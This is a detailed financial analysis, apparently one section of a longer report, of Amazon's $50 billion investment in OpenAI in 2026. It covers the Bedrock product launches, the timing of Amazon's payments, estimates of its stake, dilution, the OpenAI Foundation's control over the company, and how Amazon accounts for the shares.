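AWS announced its first products under the new terms on 28 April, one day after the amendment, so the companies had clearly prepared them in advance. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) listed OpenAI's latest models, its coding agent Codex, and Bedrock Managed Agents, a service for running agents. Until the amendment, Microsoft's API exclusivity had ruled out direct access to the models on Bedrock.

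The models and Codex moved from preview to full commercial release on 1 June. AWS's prices match OpenAI's own, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026), so customers choose Bedrock mainly because they can keep their existing AWS logins, security controls and activity logs, and because what they spend on OpenAI's models counts towards any spending they have promised AWS. A company that has committed to spend $10 million in a year but has spent only $9 million can use the last $1 million for OpenAI's models.

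Newer models followed through the summer, and Amazon (2026) lists their launch dates. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the first GPT-6 model on 8 September. In November AWS began selling a business version of ChatGPT through AWS Marketplace, its online shop for other companies' software, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*. The listing changes how companies buy and pay for ChatGPT, but it does not mean that ChatGPT runs on AWS.

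OpenAI (2026) announced the latest additions on 1 December at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. They included models for finding security flaws, but only approved customers can use these models.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS customers could buy or try | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | OpenAI models, Codex and Bedrock Managed Agents, in limited preview | AWS |
| 1 June | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex | AWS |
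| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Amazon |
| 11 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards set for defensive security work, for eligible customers | Amazon |
| 8 September | GPT-6 Astra | AWS |
| 9 November | ChatGPT Enterprise, through AWS Marketplace | OpenAI |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Cyber, for eligible customers | OpenAI |

OpenAI is offering companies in essential services up to $25 million in AWS credits to attract users for the security models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). Each eligible customer can receive $50,000, so the full $25 million would cover 500 customers.

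Bedrock Managed Agents is very probably the Stateful Runtime Environment under a new name. AWS's launch announcement and product page do not use the old name, but the service closely matches the February description. AWS and OpenAI developed it together, it keeps context and memory through long tasks, and it works with AgentCore, Amazon's existing tools for running agents.

The service runs OpenAI's models inside the harness that OpenAI built for Codex. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and keeps it working towards a goal. AgentCore supplies the computers on which the agents act. Each agent has its own AWS identity and permissions, and both the runtime and the models stay inside AWS, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*. Before the amendment, keeping the runtime and models inside AWS would have raised the question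 at the centre of Microsoft's complaint.

In February the companies expected to launch the runtime within a few months. They met that target with the limited preview in April. By 1 December the service was in public preview, which is open to customers without an invitation but is not a full release. In *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’* (Haranas, 2026), Matt Wood, AWS's head of AI, says he expects agents to run for "hours, days, weeks, years". The service first appeared in April, so it cannot yet have run an agent for a year.

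AWS does not work exclusively with OpenAI either. On 2 December it announced managed agents built on Anthropic's Claude, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026).

### Whether AWS sells Frontier

None of these launches included Frontier, the only product for which AWS has an exclusive right. Frontier does not appear in Amazon's record of OpenAI products on Bedrock or in Newsroom America's summary of the December announcement, which covers the models, Codex, Managed Agents and ChatGPT Enterprise. If AWS had started selling Frontier to the public, OpenAI would have had good reason to mention it at AWS's conference.

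Most likely, AWS does not yet sell Frontier under that name, at least not openly. It could be selling Frontier privately to a few large customers, as OpenAI did at first. OpenAI may also have moved some of Frontier's functions into other products. Managed Agents already provides part of what OpenAI promised with Frontier, including memory, identities and permissions, but AWS designed it for agents that use OpenAI's models. Frontier was also meant to manage agents from other suppliers. AgentCore, which works with any model, does some of that job, so AWS may need Frontier less than it expected in February.

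No published figures show how widely companies use Frontier. OpenAI named some early customers and said dozens had tried its approach, but it did not disclose revenue or the number of users or agents. Amazon said in April that more than 4 million people used Codex each week, but that figure included all Codex users, not just those on AWS.

OpenAI's claim about Bedrock is also hard to interpret. In December it announced that its models had "grown faster than any other provider" there in less than six months, but it gave no number. The models had started from almost nothing, so they could have grown fastest without adding the most customers. A supplier that grows tenfold from 100 customers to 1,000 adds far fewer than one that doubles from 20,000 to 40,000.

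## What Amazon paid, and why it paid early

Amazon invested the $50 billion in at least three payments, the last in late July 2026, months before OpenAI could have gone public. Amazon has never explained why it paid the final $35 billion so soon. The payment dates help test the explanations others have offered.

### Three sums in five months

Amazon bought $15.0 billion of OpenAI shares in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion in the weeks after 30 June, according to PYMNTS. PYMNTS did not give exact days, but other evidence narrows down the dates of the later purchases.

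Amazon probably paid the $13.7 billion in May or June. When it filed its first-quarter report on 30 April, it disclosed that it had bought $5.0 billion of Anthropic shares since the end of March. It described its $35 billion commitment to OpenAI in the same note but mentioned no new purchase of OpenAI shares. Amazon is unlikely to have disclosed a $5 billion purchase and left out one of $13.7 billion.

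OpenAI received the last of the money in the week of 27 July, according to Zhang's summary of the Financial Times report. The letter sets a notice period of six business days, so Amazon probably sent its final notice between 17 and 23 July, or earlier if OpenAI delayed the closing. Either of the later sums may combine several smaller purchases.

| Amount | When Amazon paid | Shares at $687.69 | Total paid so far |
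|---|---|---|---|
| $15.0 billion | First quarter; due on 31 March | 21.8 million | $15.0 billion |
| $13.7 billion | Second quarter, probably May or June | About 19.9 million | $28.7 billion |
| $21.3 billion | July, with the last of it in the final week | About 31.0 million | $50.0 billion |

Some of the August coverage treated the last two payments as one. For example, *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, described an early transfer of the remaining $35 billion. The error matters because the letter would normally have required a single payment of the whole $35 billion if OpenAI had met the milestones, so payment in parts suggests that Amazon paid for a different reason.

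### Why Amazon paid: the competing accounts

Amazon's July report covers the amounts, the periods and what happens to the shares later. 金融界's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (2026), a Chinese news item that closely paraphrases this part of the report, lists the three sums, the conversion of the preferred stock if OpenAI goes public, and the limits Amazon expects on selling its shares afterwards. It contains no reason for the purchases and no statement that OpenAI had met the milestones. According to PYMNTS, The Information also noted that Amazon did not specify a reason.

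The letter let Amazon buy at any time, so its silence about a milestone is only weak evidence that none forced the purchase. Still, Amazon would probably have mentioned a milestone that forced it to spend tens of billions of dollars.

Some summaries nonetheless imply that OpenAI met the milestones. Drecksler writes that Amazon's filing "doesn't say which milestones released the money", which assumes that some did. This is unlikely, because if OpenAI had met the milestones in May, Amazon would normally have owed the full $35 billion that quarter, and it paid only $13.7 billion.

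The payments could still fit the milestone explanation in two ways. Amazon might have bought $13.7 billion of shares by choice, before OpenAI met the milestones in July and required Amazon to buy the rest. Or OpenAI might have met the milestones in the second quarter, when Amazon had regulatory approval to buy only some of the shares, so that Amazon had to buy those at once and the rest later.

According to the Financial Times account that Zhang summarised, OpenAI had reached neither trigger, which contradicts both versions. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because if the newspaper's sources were wrong about the secret definition of the milestones, they could also have been wrong about whether OpenAI had met them.

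The newspaper's explanation, attributed to people familiar with the matter, was that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their contract in April. The dates fit this explanation well. Microsoft and OpenAI announced the amendment on 27 April. Amazon had apparently bought none of the second block of shares by 30 April, then spent $13.7 billion on them by the end of June.

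The amendment also let Amazon sell OpenAI's models, which it badly wanted to do. The next day Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, said customers had asked for the models "for a really long time", according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). Amazon also had good reason to hold back its money until the companies had settled their dispute with Microsoft.

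Zhang writes that the amendment cleared the way for AWS to supply OpenAI with computing, but AWS already had a contract to do that. The amendment instead changed where OpenAI could sell its products. Amazon had also already signed the $35 billion commitment in February, so its later "agreement" to invest in full must have been either a decision to use its right to buy early or an unpublished change to the contract.

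The amendment explains why Amazon became willing to pay, but not why it paid within three months. Amazon could have waited until 2027 or 2028 and bought the same shares at the same price.

The trade article *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) described the investment as a way to trade capital for AI computing demand and cloud growth. That may well explain why Amazon invested at all. But OpenAI had promised in February, before Amazon had paid anything, to buy another $100 billion of AWS services, so Amazon did not need to pay the $35 billion early to win that contract.

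In October Amazon named OpenAI among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements in the previous three months. It did not disclose the size or terms of OpenAI's agreement. Amazon may have won the agreement by paying early, but no public evidence links the two.

Amazon most likely bought the shares by choice, after the Microsoft dispute had ended. The evidence for this is the contract, the dates and the Financial Times report. Amazon's reasons for not waiting longer have to be inferred, and they depend on what waiting would have been worth.

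### What early payment cost

The simplest cost of paying early is lost interest. At an assumed rate of 4%, $35 billion would earn $1.4 billion a year. That rate is reasonable, since the $1.135 billion of interest Amazon earned in the first quarter works out at roughly 3.4% a year on the average of its opening and closing cash and securities, $123.0 billion and $143.1 billion. The fixed-rate dollar bonds it issued in March pay between 3.85% and 6.05%, so the cost would be higher if Amazon had to borrow more to pay OpenAI early.

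The total also depends on when Amazon would otherwise have paid. The table shows simple interest before tax, assuming Amazon paid $13.7 billion on 1 June and $21.3 billion on 31 July.

| If Amazon had waited until | Interest at 3.4% | Interest at 4% | Interest at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 31 December 2027 | $1.8 billion | $2.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
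| 31 December 2028 | $3.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $5.2 billion |

OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, and the listing would have obliged Amazon to pay by about then. The first row is therefore the best estimate if the listing goes ahead on time. At 4%, the lost interest adds about $27 to the $687.69 Amazon paid for each share.

By paying early, Amazon also gave up the chance to wait and see. A call option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. In theory, the holder of an ordinary call option on a share that pays no dividend should not use it early, because they can keep earning interest on their money, watch what happens and still pay the same price later.

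For example, suppose OpenAI had reached the end of 2028 without listing or meeting the milestones. If its shares were then worth $1,000, Amazon could have bought the second block for $35 billion and made a paper profit of $15.9 billion, the same as if it had bought in 2026. If the shares were worth $400, Amazon could have chosen not to buy, but because it bought early, it would have a loss of $14.6 billion.

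But Amazon's right to wait was worth less than an ordinary option, because OpenAI could also force it to buy. Waiting protected Amazon mainly if OpenAI did not list its shares or meet the milestones by the deadline, or if something as serious as a bankruptcy released Amazon from having to buy.

These are also the cases in which the shares would probably have lost the most value. Suppose there was a 15% chance that Amazon would have escaped the obligation, and that the shares would then have been worth half what it had agreed to pay. The right to walk away would have saved Amazon an average of $2.6 billion, more than the interest it lost by not waiting until mid-2027. With a 5% chance, the average saving would have been about $0.9 billion. Nobody outside the companies can estimate the odds with much confidence, but the cost of paying early includes the loss of this right as well as the interest.

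OpenAI's higher valuation in November made Amazon's fixed price more valuable, but it doesn't justify the decision to pay in July. Amazon could still have bought the shares in November for $687.69 each, provided its right to buy had not ended by then.

### What Amazon could gain

Paying early may have made Amazon's stake more certain. 新浪网's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026), another Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, emphasised that Amazon had secured its stake before OpenAI began the listing process it expected in 2027. But a listing would not have prevented Amazon from investing, since it would have triggered the purchase.

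There was a greater risk that Amazon would lose its right to buy the shares for another reason, particularly if one of the companies ended the joint collaboration agreement. Paying removed that risk. However, the risk was probably highest in March and April, when Microsoft was objecting to the products the agreement covered, and Amazon did not pay until the risk had eased. Fear of losing the shares therefore seems unlikely to have been its main motive, although it may have played a part.

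OpenAI's need for cash is a more convincing reason. At the rate OpenAI expects to burn cash in 2026, $35 billion would last it about nine months. Without Amazon's early payment, it might have had to wait until 2027 for the money, raise more from other investors or spend less.

Amazon had more reason than an investment fund to avoid that last outcome, because OpenAI had promised to buy $138 billion of services from AWS. If OpenAI ran short of cash, it might delay those orders or try to renegotiate them, and Amazon could lose sales as well as the value of its shares in OpenAI.

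Amazon might have needed to protect only a small amount of sales to justify the cost. In the third quarter, AWS made about 39 cents of operating income from each dollar of sales. At that margin, earning back $1.4 billion of interest would take about $3.6 billion of sales, less than 3% of what OpenAI had promised to spend. The sales needed could be considerably higher, because very large customers usually negotiate discounts and AWS has to build data centres to serve them.

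Early payment may also have earned Amazon some goodwill. Amazon competes with other cloud companies for OpenAI's business. The money gave it something to bargain with, and it may have received better terms or early access to products in return. This is speculation, as neither company has announced such an exchange.

The best explanation on the public evidence is that Amazon paid early because the end of the Microsoft dispute made it safer to pay, and OpenAI's need for money gave Amazon a reason not to wait. The Financial Times report supports the first reason, while the second is an inference from OpenAI's finances and its contract with AWS.

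### Whether Amazon could afford it

Amazon had enough cash to pay the remaining $35 billion. At the end of March, after paying OpenAI the first $15 billion, it held $101.8 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $41.3 billion in marketable securities. The remaining $35 billion was about a quarter of that $143.1 billion total.

Amazon could also have borrowed at short notice. It had $20 billion of bank credit and a programme for issuing up to $30 billion of commercial paper (short-term corporate debt), and it owed nothing under either.

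But Amazon was already spending heavily on data centres. On 30 July, the day before Amazon disclosed the final payment, Andy Jassy said the company would spend $220 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). That was $20 billion more than it had planned in February. Amazon had spent $44.2 billion on property and equipment in the first quarter, which left about $176 billion for the rest of the year.

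Analysts often judge whether a company can pay for such spending from its free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon reported free cash flow that was still positive, at $1.2 billion, for the twelve months to March, but had fallen to minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. In the later period, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, and it spent about $210.7 billion on property and equipment, net of sales and incentives.

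Those figures exclude the investment in OpenAI, because Amazon does not deduct purchases of other companies' shares when it calculates free cash flow. Amazon made all three OpenAI payments in the twelve months to September, and subtracting them increases the shortfall from $42.4 billion to $92.4 billion. Amazon also bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026). Subtracting that purchase as well brings the shortfall to more than $100 billion.

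Amazon had to cover a gap of that size from its savings or by borrowing. It had already issued $37.0 billion of dollar bonds and €14.5 billion of euro bonds in March 2026, worth about $53.8 billion together. Its long-term debt had risen from $65.6 billion to $119.1 billion in three months.

The bonds raised slightly more than the whole OpenAI investment. Amazon said the money was for "general corporate purposes", and it went into the same pool that pays for data centres, so the similar amounts don't show that Amazon issued the bonds to pay for the investment. Without the investment, though, Amazon could have borrowed less or kept more cash.

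The debt was not an immediate strain. Amazon owed $5.9 billion in principal and interest on its long-term debt for the rest of 2026 and $13.6 billion in 2027. Its bonds had an average of 14.2 years left to run, and some of the March bonds do not fall due until 2076.

Amazon's profits are a less reliable guide to what it could afford. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) reports that Amazon's second-quarter net income included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from its investments. Most of this came from raising the book value of its Anthropic stake, which increased reported profit but provided no cash to pay OpenAI.

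Operating income is a better comparison. Amazon's was $27.5 billion in the second quarter, 43% more than a year earlier (Amazon, 2026). The interest it gives up on $35 billion, at 4%, is about $350 million a quarter, or 1.3% of operating income.

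## How large the stake is and who owns the rest of OpenAI

Amazon owns about 5.9% of OpenAI, judging by the share numbers it published in February. Most press reports put the stake at about 5%, and Amazon declined to comment on the percentage, according to Zhang's summary of the Financial Times report.

### Working out the percentage

The two blocks of shares in Amazon's 8-K come to 72,707,506 in all, at about $687.69 each.

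OpenAI has not published its total number of shares, which is needed to calculate Amazon's percentage, but the funding round allows an estimate. A post-money valuation is normally the price of one new share multiplied by the fully diluted number of shares, which counts all existing shares and those that could be created through options, warrants and conversions. Dividing the $852 billion valuation by the price of $687.69 per share gives about 1.239 billion shares. Amazon's 72.7 million shares are 5.9% of that total.

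Dividing $50 billion by $852 billion gives the same answer, because both figures are based on the same share price. But the share count can also be used to check other claims about the stake, and it shows the size of the round. OpenAI had about 1.062 billion shares beforehand and agreed to issue about 177 million more, of which Amazon took 73 million.

The estimate covers ownership after Amazon had paid in full and assumes that each Series C share converts into one common share. If all the other investors had already paid, Amazon owned about 1.8% of OpenAI after its first $15 billion, 3.5% at the end of June and 5.9% by the end of July.

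### Why the press reports say 5%

Amazon's shares would be exactly 5% of OpenAI if the company had about 1.454 billion shares, which is 215 million more than the valuation implies. Those extra shares would be worth $148 billion at Amazon's purchase price.

The press figure of about 5% also fits poorly with the valuation of about $852 billion that Zhang gives alongside it. Five per cent of $852 billion is $42.6 billion, which is $7.4 billion less than the $50 billion Amazon had just paid at that valuation.

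Rounding does not explain the difference between 5.9% and "about 5%", since 5.9% rounds to 6%. The figure would fall below 5.5% only if OpenAI had another 83 million shares. Someone may have dropped the decimal or used "about 5%" loosely. Lee also gives about 5%, but that article appeared two days after the Financial Times report and may have taken the number from it, so it is weak confirmation.

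Employee options are a less likely explanation than they first appear, because the $852 billion valuation should already include them. Leaving out unexercised options would raise Amazon's percentage. If 100 million of the 1.239 billion shares were unexercised options, Amazon would own 6.4% of the issued shares. The same is true of shares that OpenAI had promised to other investors in the round but had not yet issued.

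Amazon's stake could be as low as 5% only if the $852 billion valuation left out some shares. The best documented candidate is the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, which may give the Foundation more shares in 2040. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, puts the Foundation's rights to further shares, presumably this warrant, at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. If those rights covered the missing 215 million shares, the Foundation would have valued each right at about $125. That is possible for a right that pays off only if the share price rises a great deal, but no source gives the number of shares. OpenAI also maintains that the warrant does not dilute anyone today, so a journalist would have had little reason to count it.

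Later share sales can be ruled out more firmly. To reduce Amazon's stake to 5% by August, OpenAI would have had to issue more new shares in four months than it sold in the whole $122 billion round. It arranged for current and former employees to sell about $7 billion of stock at the $852 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Those shares already existed, so the sale did not dilute Amazon or any other shareholder.

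That summer, OpenAI was also discussing whether to give the US government a separate 5% stake, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). The talks were preliminary and had produced no agreement, according to Sacra. If OpenAI issued new shares for the government, Amazon's stake would fall from 5.9% to 5.6%. If existing shareholders gave up some of their shares instead, the effect on Amazon's stake would depend on which shareholders did so.

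The reported figure might also come from the wrong valuation. OpenAI was hoping to go public at $1 trillion or more, and $50 billion is 5% of $1 trillion. This would be an easy mistake, but there is no evidence that anyone made it.

The sources indicate that the warrant exists and that a government stake is possible, but none of them connects either to the reported figure. The simplest explanation is that the figure was loosely rounded, and 5.9% is the better estimate.

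OpenAI's listing documents should eventually settle how large Amazon's stake is. OpenAI filed a confidential draft of its S-1 on 8 June, according to *OpenAI*, a research note from the data company PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). It must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. A US prospectus normally names every holder of more than 5% of a class of voting stock, so whether Amazon is named could depend on whether its stake is 5.0% or 5.9%.

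### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI completed a recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, exchanging old financial claims on the company for new shares. Before then, investors in its profit-making arm were entitled only to a share of profits. Any profits above 100 times the value of their original holding would have gone to the non-profit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The recapitalisation removed the profit caps and gave everyone ordinary equity.

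According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company.

Microsoft's stake had previously been 32%, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Foundation's stake is harder to compare with what it held before. The non-profit had owned only about 2%, based on reporting from 2023, but was also entitled to all profits above the caps, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by critics of the change. It gave up that entitlement, which would have been worth a great deal if OpenAI became extremely profitable, in return for a much larger share of the company's ordinary value.

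The warrant restores part of that claim. The Foundation receives more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the number of shares grows as the price rises above that threshold. OpenAI has not published the threshold price or the number of shares covered.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the warrant covered 100 million shares at a set price of $5,000. If the shares were worth $4,000 in 2040, the Foundation would get nothing. If they were worth $10,000, it would gain $5,000 per share, or $500 billion in total. To pay that in shares, OpenAI would issue 50 million new ones. If it had issued no other shares in the meantime, Amazon's stake would fall from 5.9% to 5.6%.

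### How the 2026 round diluted the earlier owners

A shareholder who buys nothing in a funding round keeps the same number of shares but owns a smaller percentage of the company. This round reduced each earlier owner's percentage to 730/852, or about 86%, of what it had been. The Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%.

The table applies this to every October holder. For the new money, it divides each investor's payment by $852 billion.

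| Holder | Stake on 28 October 2025 | Estimated stake after the 2026 round, once fully paid | Source and date of the underlying figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| Microsoft | About 27% | 23.1%, plus any shares bought in the round | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| Employees and earlier investors | 47% | 40.3% | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| Amazon | No separate figure | 5.9% | Amazon, February 2026 |
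| SoftBank, new shares only | Earlier shares are in the 47% | 3.5% | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| Nvidia, new shares only | Any earlier shares are in the 47% | 3.5% | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| All other buyers in the round | No separate figure | 1.4% | Sacra, for the $122 billion total at 31 March 2026 |

Each of the two percentage columns adds up to 100%, but figures from different columns cannot be combined. For example, adding Amazon's 5.9% to the three October stakes gives 105.9%.

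The estimates also assume that OpenAI issued few or no new shares between October and the round. If it issued more, the Foundation, Microsoft and the October group of employees and investors would own a little less than the table shows, not counting any of the new shares they received. Amazon's figure does not depend on this assumption.

Microsoft took part in the round, but OpenAI did not disclose the size of Microsoft's investment. Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion, and individuals supplied more than $3 billion, so Microsoft cannot have invested more than about $9 billion. Its stake after the round was therefore probably between 23.1% and 24.2%.

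SoftBank's row also understates its total, because the 3.5% covers only the $30 billion it committed in February. Its older shares are counted in the group of employees and earlier investors, so that group's figure doesn't show what employees alone own. The employees' share shrank when they sold the $7 billion of stock, which was about 0.8% of the company.

Dividing the value of the Foundation's assets on one date by OpenAI's valuation on another also gives the wrong stake. The tax filing listed the Foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and the $26.8 billion in rights. Dividing that total by the $852 billion valuation of March 2026 gives a misleading 19.6%, because the Foundation had valued its shares before the new round raised their price and the total includes rights that may never turn into shares.

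OpenAI reportedly sold $11 billion of new shares in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The sale would have again reduced the stake of any shareholder who did not take part, by just under 1% of its previous size. Amazon's stake would have fallen from 5.87% to about 5.82%, the Foundation's from 22.3% to 22.1%, and Microsoft's from 23.1% to 22.9%.

Amazon's percentage can still fall when OpenAI issues new shares, because its protection against dilution normally applies only to shares sold for less than earlier investors paid. The November valuation implies about $1,000 a share, well above the $687.69 Amazon paid, so that sale would not normally have triggered an adjustment. A public listing at a high price would dilute Amazon in the same way.

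### Who controls OpenAI

Dividing Amazon's $50 billion investment by OpenAI's $852 billion valuation gives 5.9%, a reasonable estimate of what Amazon owned when it finished paying. The other headline valuations, $730 billion and $1.25 trillion, give 6.8% and 4.0%, which are not reasonable estimates. None of these percentages measures voting power, and treating them as if they did is the most common error about the stake.

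According to OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time, through special rights that no other shareholder has. Amazon would therefore not gain the right to choose a director even if it doubled its stake. The Foundation would keep its power over the board if its own stake fell from 22% to 10%, as long as those rights stayed in place.

The other shareholders have one power over the board, which OpenAI's own description doesn't mention. According to Not For Private Gain, they can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of seven, that means at most two directors a year, and the Foundation would choose their replacements.

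Amazon's votes would matter little in such a contest. Suppose every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed the removal. The other shareholders would hold about 77.7% of the votes after the 2026 round, and the removal would need 66.7%, so about six in seven of their votes would have to support it. If Microsoft joined the Foundation, the proposal would fail because only 54.6% would be left. If Amazon joined the Foundation instead, the remaining shareholders would still have 71.8%, which is enough to pass it.

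The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and the company's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide safety and security questions. The committee could therefore block a model that AWS was preparing to sell, and Amazon would have no right as a shareholder to overrule the decision.

Not For Private Gain questions whether the Foundation is as independent as this suggests, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also to serve on the company's board at first, and one of the seven was due to leave it within a year. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. If directors think mainly about the business when they act for the Foundation, the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors will not restrain the company much.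 This objection is serious, but it concerns how the Foundation uses its control, and the overlap between the boards does not transfer any of that control to Amazon.

An outside investor could not get control of OpenAI just by buying more shares, because the Foundation has appointment rights. The Foundation would also have to give up some of its rights, and OpenAI would have to give the attorneys general of California and Delaware 21 days' notice of the change. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) argues that large technology companies avoid controlling stakes in AI developers only because control would "raise red flags", but the Foundation's rights are a simpler reason in OpenAI's case.

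The commitment letter treats the Foundation as an affiliate of OpenAI, a term that covers anyone who controls the company. Under the letter, other investors, including Microsoft, SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon's subsidiary, do not become affiliates just by investing. This definition applies only to the contract and would not bind a regulator, but it shows that neither company described Amazon as a controlling shareholder.

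### Whether Amazon's shares vote

OpenAI created two kinds of stock for the round, Series C and Series C-NV. "NV" almost certainly stands for "non-voting", because companies often sell an otherwise identical non-voting class to investors who don't want votes or aren't allowed to have them. Throughout the letter, the shares Amazon agreed to buy are Series C.

Amazon's shares therefore probably carry voting rights. The "NV" in the name of the subsidiary that bought them, Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC, probably stands for Nevada, where the company is registered, rather than "non-voting". However, the published documents do not set out the voting rights of either series, and Amazon may have agreed separately to limit how it votes. Investors sometimes promise to vote with the majority or to stay neutral on certain questions.

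If Amazon has normal votes, they may matter most when the Series C holders vote separately. Investors in preferred stock usually have to approve changes that would make their rights worse. Amazon supplied 41% of the round's money, so it would own about 41% of the new preferred stock if all the investors bought one of the two series. Amazon and either SoftBank or Nvidia would together own about 66%. That could be enough to block a change to the repayment terms, for example, although Amazon would have only about 6% in a vote of all shareholders. The actual thresholds are in the certificate that OpenAI and Amazon did not publish.

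Amazon's voting power could change again when OpenAI goes public and Amazon's preferred stock becomes common stock. Under the letter, if OpenAI has more than one class of stock after listing, Amazon would receive whichever class its Series C shares convert into. If OpenAI gave founders or other insiders shares with extra votes, as some technology companies do, Amazon could lose voting power while keeping its percentage of the company.

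### Board seats, information and the investment letter

Neither company has announced a board seat for Amazon, and no Amazon executive is among the directors OpenAI lists. Amazon cannot appoint a director itself, but the Foundation could choose an Amazon nominee, or OpenAI could let Amazon send a non-voting observer to board meetings. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

Amazon very probably has some right to information. Before buying its shares, it had to join a contract that the letter calls the "IRA", almost certainly an investors' rights agreement. Such agreements usually entitle large shareholders to regular financial statements and let them buy shares in later funding rounds to maintain their percentage stake. OpenAI hasn't published its version, so its terms may differ.

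The commitment letter required OpenAI to tell Amazon about only a few events, such as a planned sale or listing. Those duties mattered while Amazon still had shares to buy, but they would not have given it ongoing access to OpenAI's accounts.

The most important missing document is probably the investment letter, which Amazon and OpenAI signed on the same day as the commitment letter. A few references in the published text show that it contained promises by both companies. If OpenAI had seriously broken its promises, Amazon could have refused to buy the second block of shares, worth $35 billion. OpenAI could have refused to sell that block if Amazon or one of its affiliates had failed to comply with "Section 9 of Part B of Exhibit A". The subject of that section is unknown.

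Companies often use a separate letter to give one investor rights that others lack, or to limit what that investor can do. Amazon's investment letter might give it an observer seat or extra information. It might also stop Amazon from buying more shares, or restrict which Amazon employees can see OpenAI's confidential plans, since Amazon also owns a large stake in Anthropic. Paying the full $50 billion ended Amazon's commitment to buy shares, but nothing in the published text ends the investment letter, so its promises may still apply.

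## What the stake is worth and when Amazon could sell

Amazon paid $50 billion for its OpenAI shares. They would be worth about $73 billion at the valuation OpenAI's newest investors accepted in November 2026. Amazon's accounts at the end of September probably still showed them at $50 billion. Amazon cannot sell the shares on a stock exchange until OpenAI lists, and probably not for several months after that.

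### How Amazon records the shares

OpenAI's shares have no market price, so Amazon values its stake starting from the price it paid, as US accounting rules allow for holdings in private companies. It adjusts that value if an identical or similar OpenAI share sells at a different price, and must lower it if there are other signs that the stake has lost value (impairment). Amazon reports these gains and losses under "other income", which counts towards net income but not operating income.

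Amazon's accounts for 31 March show the first $15 billion at cost. The group of private holdings that includes OpenAI grew by $31.9 billion during the quarter, from $16.2 billion to $48.1 billion, and $17.2 billion of that growth came from Anthropic's preferred stock. The remaining $14.7 billion is slightly less than Amazon had just paid OpenAI, so Amazon can't have recorded a gain on its OpenAI stake unless its other holdings fell sharply. Amazon attributed almost all of the quarter's $12.3 billion of upward price adjustments to Anthropic.

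Amazon's results for the next two quarters show no sign of a gain on OpenAI either. Amazon attributed its second-quarter other income mainly to Anthropic. In the third quarter, it reported operating income of $28.1 billion and net income of $20.7 billion. Operating income alone, taxed at the first-quarter rate of 24%, would have produced net income of $21.4 billion. A gain of several billion dollars on OpenAI would have raised the reported figure well above that, unless a loss elsewhere offset it. Amazon therefore probably valued the stake at what it had paid so far, $28.7 billion in June and $50.0 billion in September.

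If the shares OpenAI sold in November are similar enough to Series C, Amazon would have to raise the value of its stake by about $23 billion before tax in its accounts for the last quarter of 2026. That is roughly four-fifths of its third-quarter operating income. The increase would be smaller if the new shares carry better rights, because part of their higher price would be for those rights.

### Why Anthropic produced a gain and OpenAI did not

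Amazon uses the same method for its Anthropic preferred stock. In the first quarter, Amazon (2026) recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic, about $12.3 billion of which came from raising the value of the preferred stock to match a new price. Both companies' share prices had risen sharply by early 2026. Amazon already owned most of its Anthropic stake before the rise, but it bought its OpenAI shares at the new price, so it had no gain to record on them. That price valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the round, up from $500 billion in October 2025.

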